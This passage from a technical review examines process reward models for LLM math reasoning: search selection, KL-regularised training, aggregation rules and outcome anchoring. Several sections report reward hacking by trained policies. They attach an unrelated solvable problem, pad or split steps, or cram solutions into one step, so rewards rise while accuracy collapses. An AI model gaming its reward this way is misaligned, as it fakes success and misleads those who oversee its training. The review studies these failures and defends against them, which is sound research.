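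A PRM has more chances to make a mistake when a search uses it after every step. If the search keeps a wrong step 5% of the time, it avoids all such errors in a ten-step solution only about 60% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues report that replacing Qwen's PRM with PRISM improved accuracy by up to 22% in guided search and 33% in Best-of-N. Their experiments don't test the theorem directly, because they added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer instead of keeping the single highest-scoring solution. The MATH results come from only 100 problems.

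A PRM's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well it will work in such a search. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used six PRMs to guide two generators on MATH500, with Best-of-N and two kinds of search. Skywork-PRM-7B had only a moderate ProcessBench score but came first in four of the six comparisons. One likely reason is that ProcessBench counts errors at a fixed threshold on other models' solutions, while selection depends on how the PRM ranks the best-looking solutions from one generator.

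### How training magnifies an overrated step

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. Trainers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions. For a single step with reward *r*, the trainer maximises

average of *r* − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy has a known formula,

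π\*(step) = π_ref(step) · exp( *r*(step) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio between a wrong step and a right one is therefore

π\*(wrong) / π\*(right) = π_ref(wrong) / π_ref(right) · exp( ( *r*(wrong) − *r*(right) ) / β )

Suppose the starting model writes "3 × 12 = 36" 90% of the time and "3 × 12 = 38" 10% of the time, and the PRM scores the right step 0.8 and the wrong one 1.0.

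| Penalty weight β | Factor by which the wrong step gains | Final probability of the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.04 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

*Math-Shepherd* used a weight of 0.04, and Rahman and colleagues, who developed ScalePRM, used 0.001. Training usually stops long before it reaches this optimum, and GRPO rescales the rewards, so the table exaggerates the effect in a typical run. But it shows why a small scoring error can matter so much, and why an exploit that the starting model almost never writes can become common.

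Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a PRM that overrates both steps by the same amount does no harm here. Even a slight preference for a particular kind of wrong step, however, can do a lot of harm.

If the reward only approves or rejects whole solutions, the best policy under a very small penalty is the starting model restricted to approved solutions. With *p* = 30% and *a* = 20%, this policy is right 68% of the time, the same as the Best-of-N ceiling. With no penalty, every mixture of approved solutions earns the same reward, even if every solution in it is wrong, so training can end far below the ceiling. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policies trained on PRM scores reached rewards above 0.9 while their accuracy stayed near zero.

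### Three ways to earn reward without solving the problem

Rahman and colleagues describe what such policies learn to do. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems, sampling 16 solutions per problem. Their main PRM writes an explanation before judging each step and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. Its labels came from a vote among a judge's repeated checks, not from outcomes. But the exploits depend mostly on how the researchers turned the PRM's output into a reward, so a PRM trained on rollout labels would probably be vulnerable to them too.

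The simplest reward used only the PRM's final verdict, not its step scores. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1, while accuracy on MATH500 and on AIME, a high-school competition, fell to near zero. The policy had learned to attach an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM's verdict was based on that problem instead. The same exploit worked against an ORM after about 400 training steps. The researchers stopped the exploit by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

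A second reward added the share of steps that the PRM accepted:

reward = 0.4 · (accepted steps / all steps) + 0.6 · verdict

The policy responded by splitting simple operations into many small steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. If each version contains one rejected step, the share of accepted steps rises from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But GRPO, as used here, divides differences in reward by their standard deviation within the group. When all 16 solutions get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of accepted steps, and the division turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages.

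A third reward, taken from earlier work, had the opposite effect. Each step earned +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in its solution, and the trainers then subtracted the average over all steps in the group. Suppose a group consists of a one-step solution and a ten-step solution, and the PRM accepts every step. The single step earns 1 and each of the ten steps earns 0.1, so the average over the eleven steps is 0.18. The single step is 0.82 above the average, and each of the ten steps is 0.08 below it. The longer solution therefore gets a negative advantage even though the PRM accepted all its steps, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step.

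### Sum, mean, minimum or last step

These exploits are a reason to compare the common ways of combining step scores. Suppose a sound solution has four steps that each score 0.9, and a flawed one has steps that score 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. A policy can pad the flawed solution by starting it with six true but empty statements that each score 0.95.

| Rule | Sound | Flawed | Flawed and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
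| Sum | 3.6 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When step scores are summed, padding makes the flawed solution score higher than the sound one. Averaging the scores reduces the benefit of padding but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, notes that sums in general let a few high scores compensate for a wrong step, so a policy can earn reward by writing "thinking" steps without ever solving the problem.

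Padding a solution doesn't raise its score under the minimum or last-step rule, but both rules have other weaknesses. With the minimum, one sound step wrongly scored low gives a sound solution a low score. Every extra step adds another chance of this error, so the rule favours short solutions. *PRPO* (2026) objects that the minimum also discards most of the PRM's information about the other steps. The last step's score is close to an outcome score, especially if the PRM learned from rollouts, so relying on it loses most of the benefit of having a PRM.

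*Stop Summation* (2025) compared the sum and the minimum in reinforcement learning. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, even when the researchers added a reward for correct final answers. With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 steps, but this only delayed exploitation. At step 270, the accuracy of the final answers fell sharply while the reward from the PRM kept rising, and this happened in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

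Another remedy is to reward each step with the difference between its score and the previous step's score. The intermediate scores then cancel when the rewards are added up, as they do with advantages, so the six empty statements earn nothing extra. Liu and colleagues describe a method of this kind, and another that caps high step rewards so that a policy gains less by collecting many of them.

### The trained system writes the next labels

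Developers often use the newly trained system to generate the next dataset, and perhaps also to complete the partial solutions, so its tendencies affect the next set of labels. Whether the labels get worse as a result depends largely on whether anyone checks the new solutions against known answers.

Suppose a system trained with a faulty PRM has learned the false identity cos(180° − θ) = cos θ. If the system also serves as the completer, its rollouts from a step using this identity fail the answer check, so the next PRM can still learn to reject the step. If the developer instead uses the old PRM to label the new solutions, the step gets a high score again.

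Answer checks do not catch flaws that leave the answer right, such as the claim that there are two days in a day. Suppose 10% of the solutions with right answers contain such a flaw, and the PRM scores these solutions slightly higher, so that each round of training multiplies the odds of the flaw by an invented factor of 1.2. The share would reach 22% after five rounds and 41% after ten. A PRM that scored these solutions lower would reduce the share instead, and answer checks would not counteract the change in either case.

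A better system also repairs more wrong steps when it acts as the completer, which makes the next hard labels more lenient.

### Do the errors accumulate?

*Math-Shepherd* includes one round of this loop. The researchers trained Mistral-7B with their PRM as the reward, then used the same PRM to select among the improved model's answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with 256 candidates.

| Way of choosing the answer | Before training | After training |
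|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.1 | 42.3 |
| ORM | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| PRM | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| Majority vote weighted by the PRM | 38.3 | 43.5 |

The PRM went from beating majority voting by 2.2 points to trailing it by 1.2. The researchers suspected that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy. The ORM also lost its lead, so step labels derived from outcomes can't be the only cause. On the easier GSM8K problems, the PRM still beat majority voting, 88.4% to 87.4%, and on MATH500 it was still useful for weighting votes.

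Labels that come only from the policy can fail much more badly. Rahman and colleagues treated the most common answer among the policy's 16 solutions as correct. At first, training went about as well as with real answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the drift of a reward model directly, though on a different task. The researchers trained models to compare two responses and explain their choice, and a second reward model scored the explanations by predicting how well they would match human critiques. When they froze the second model, its accuracy gradually declined as the policy changed. When they kept updating it on the policy's latest explanations, using a subset of the data that had human critiques, its accuracy stayed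 high. The full method made each training step 26% longer for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one.

There is also evidence against steady drift. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a reward with the true accuracy of the policy's own answers over 100 training steps and 25,600 samples. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so on average the reward never overrated the policy's answers. But this reward scores only answers, so the policy had no step scores to inflate. 100 training steps may also be too few to reveal drift, since the minimum rule in *Stop Summation* still showed no sign of failure at step 200.

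These experiments show that a fixed reward model can become less reliable as the policy changes, and that labels without an outside check can collapse. None of them follows the errors in step labels through several complete rounds of labelling and retraining, so they don't show how fast errors build up when every round includes new rollouts and a new answer check.

### Anchoring the reward to real outcomes

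Knowing the answers to even a small share of the training problems helps. Under the minimum rule, *Stop Summation* reduced exploitation and raised the average benchmark score from 49.3 to 53.3 by including answers for 800 of its 8,000 training problems. Training with summed step rewards collapsed with or without the answers, so outcome checks don't make up for a badly designed step reward.

A policy trained only on the PRM in *PAPO* (2026) fell to 2.4% accuracy on OlympiadBench after 1,000 steps. On harder problems, its responses became two to three times as long and drifted off topic. *PAPO* therefore rewards right answers first and uses the PRM only to compare solutions whose answers are right. If four right solutions have PRM scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their average is 0.6, and their extra credit before any rescaling is +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. A wrong solution gets nothing from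 the PRM, however convincing it looks. This method did better than outcome rewards alone on both OlympiadBench and MATH500. Liu and colleagues note that multiplying the two rewards had brought only small and inconsistent gains.

Wang and colleagues use a similar rule and reward a good explanation only if the model also chose the right response. Their scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4% with this rule, 62.8% without it and 61.6% with no reward for explanations. The rule apparently matters less than the reward for explanations, though training without the rule stagnated in the later stages.

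PRIME (2025) keeps updating its reward model, an implicit PRM, as the policy trains. It checks the answers in the policy's new solutions, updates the PRM on the results, and adds the PRM's token scores to the outcome reward. If the policy finds a way to earn high token scores with wrong answers, the next update trains the PRM to score such solutions lower.

### Why DeepSeek left PRMs out of R1

DeepSeek decided against PRMs for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, although some of its researchers had helped write *Math-Shepherd*. The company had already explained in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it preferred fixed rules where possible because they are hard to manipulate. For example, a program can compare a boxed answer with the known one, or compile code and run it on test cases. For creative writing and other tasks without a definite answer, DeepSeek-V3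 still used a trained reward model.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why DeepSeek abandoned PRMs after trying them early in the R1 project. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model complicates the whole procedure. DeepSeek also tried a search guided by a model of step values, but that model was hard to train, so the system could not keep improving through search.

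The objection about defining steps is probably the weakest for labels made from rollouts, since OmegaPRM worked with pieces cut by length. Steps are hard to judge, as the large differences between rollout labels and human labels show. The experiments in *Stop Summation* and *PAPO* support the concern about reward hacking when the PRM is the only reward, but "inevitably" is too strong for methods that use real outcomes to decide whether a solution deserves credit. Avoiding the extra work was still reasonable for DeepSeek, which had many problems with checkable answers.

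### Where step rewards have helped

Liu and colleagues say that the value of PRMs in reinforcement learning is still debated. One argument against them is that step rewards derived from outcomes may add little information to the outcomes themselves. This argument is good but not conclusive, because rollouts produce new outcomes from chosen points in a solution, and even a reward that adds no information can help a policy learn faster if it arrives earlier. For example, the PRMs that Setlur and colleagues trained on rollouts needed far fewer samples than outcome rewards. A complete comparison would also count the compute used for rollouts and for training the PRM.

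PRIME is the clearest recent case of outcome-derived step rewards in regular use during training, and Liu and colleagues credit it with making reinforcement learning more efficient. They also cite *Stop Summation*'s method as evidence that combining step rewards with checked answers can improve math accuracy. *PRPO* shifts the step advantages to agree with the outcome advantage, which makes fluctuations in the PRM's scores less likely to push the policy in the wrong direction.

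Rahman and colleagues report the most striking result, since their reward used no answer key. Training on the PRM's verdicts, with checks on the format, gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. These figures come from one attempt per problem, and some of the test sets are small, but the lead remains over 16 attempts per problem, where the averages are 45.2% and 41.4%. Training with a PRM that judged the steps without explaining its judgements gave a 16-attempt average of 40.3%, slightly below training on checked answers.

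This is good evidence for a careful judge but weaker evidence about step rewards, because the reward in that run was only the PRM's final verdict. The PRM's labels also did not come from outcomes. In a separate comparison on three benchmarks, using the step judgements did help. The best version gave positive credit only to steps the PRM accepted and negative credit only to steps it rejected. It averaged 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, this version produced longer and longer solutions, in which the PRM found few of the errors.

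Agrawal and colleagues tested whether rewards from a PRM with fewer false positives produce a better policy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using either the original Qwen PRM or PRISM as the reward.

| Benchmark | Original PRM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2 | 42.5 |
| AMC | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| MATH500 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| Minerva Math | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0 | 4.0 |
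| AIME | 0 | 0 |

The gain on GSM8K is large, but the results on the harder benchmarks are mixed and the scores are very low. The comparison includes no policy trained on outcome rewards, so it shows that the choice of PRM matters, but not whether either PRM was better than checking the answers.
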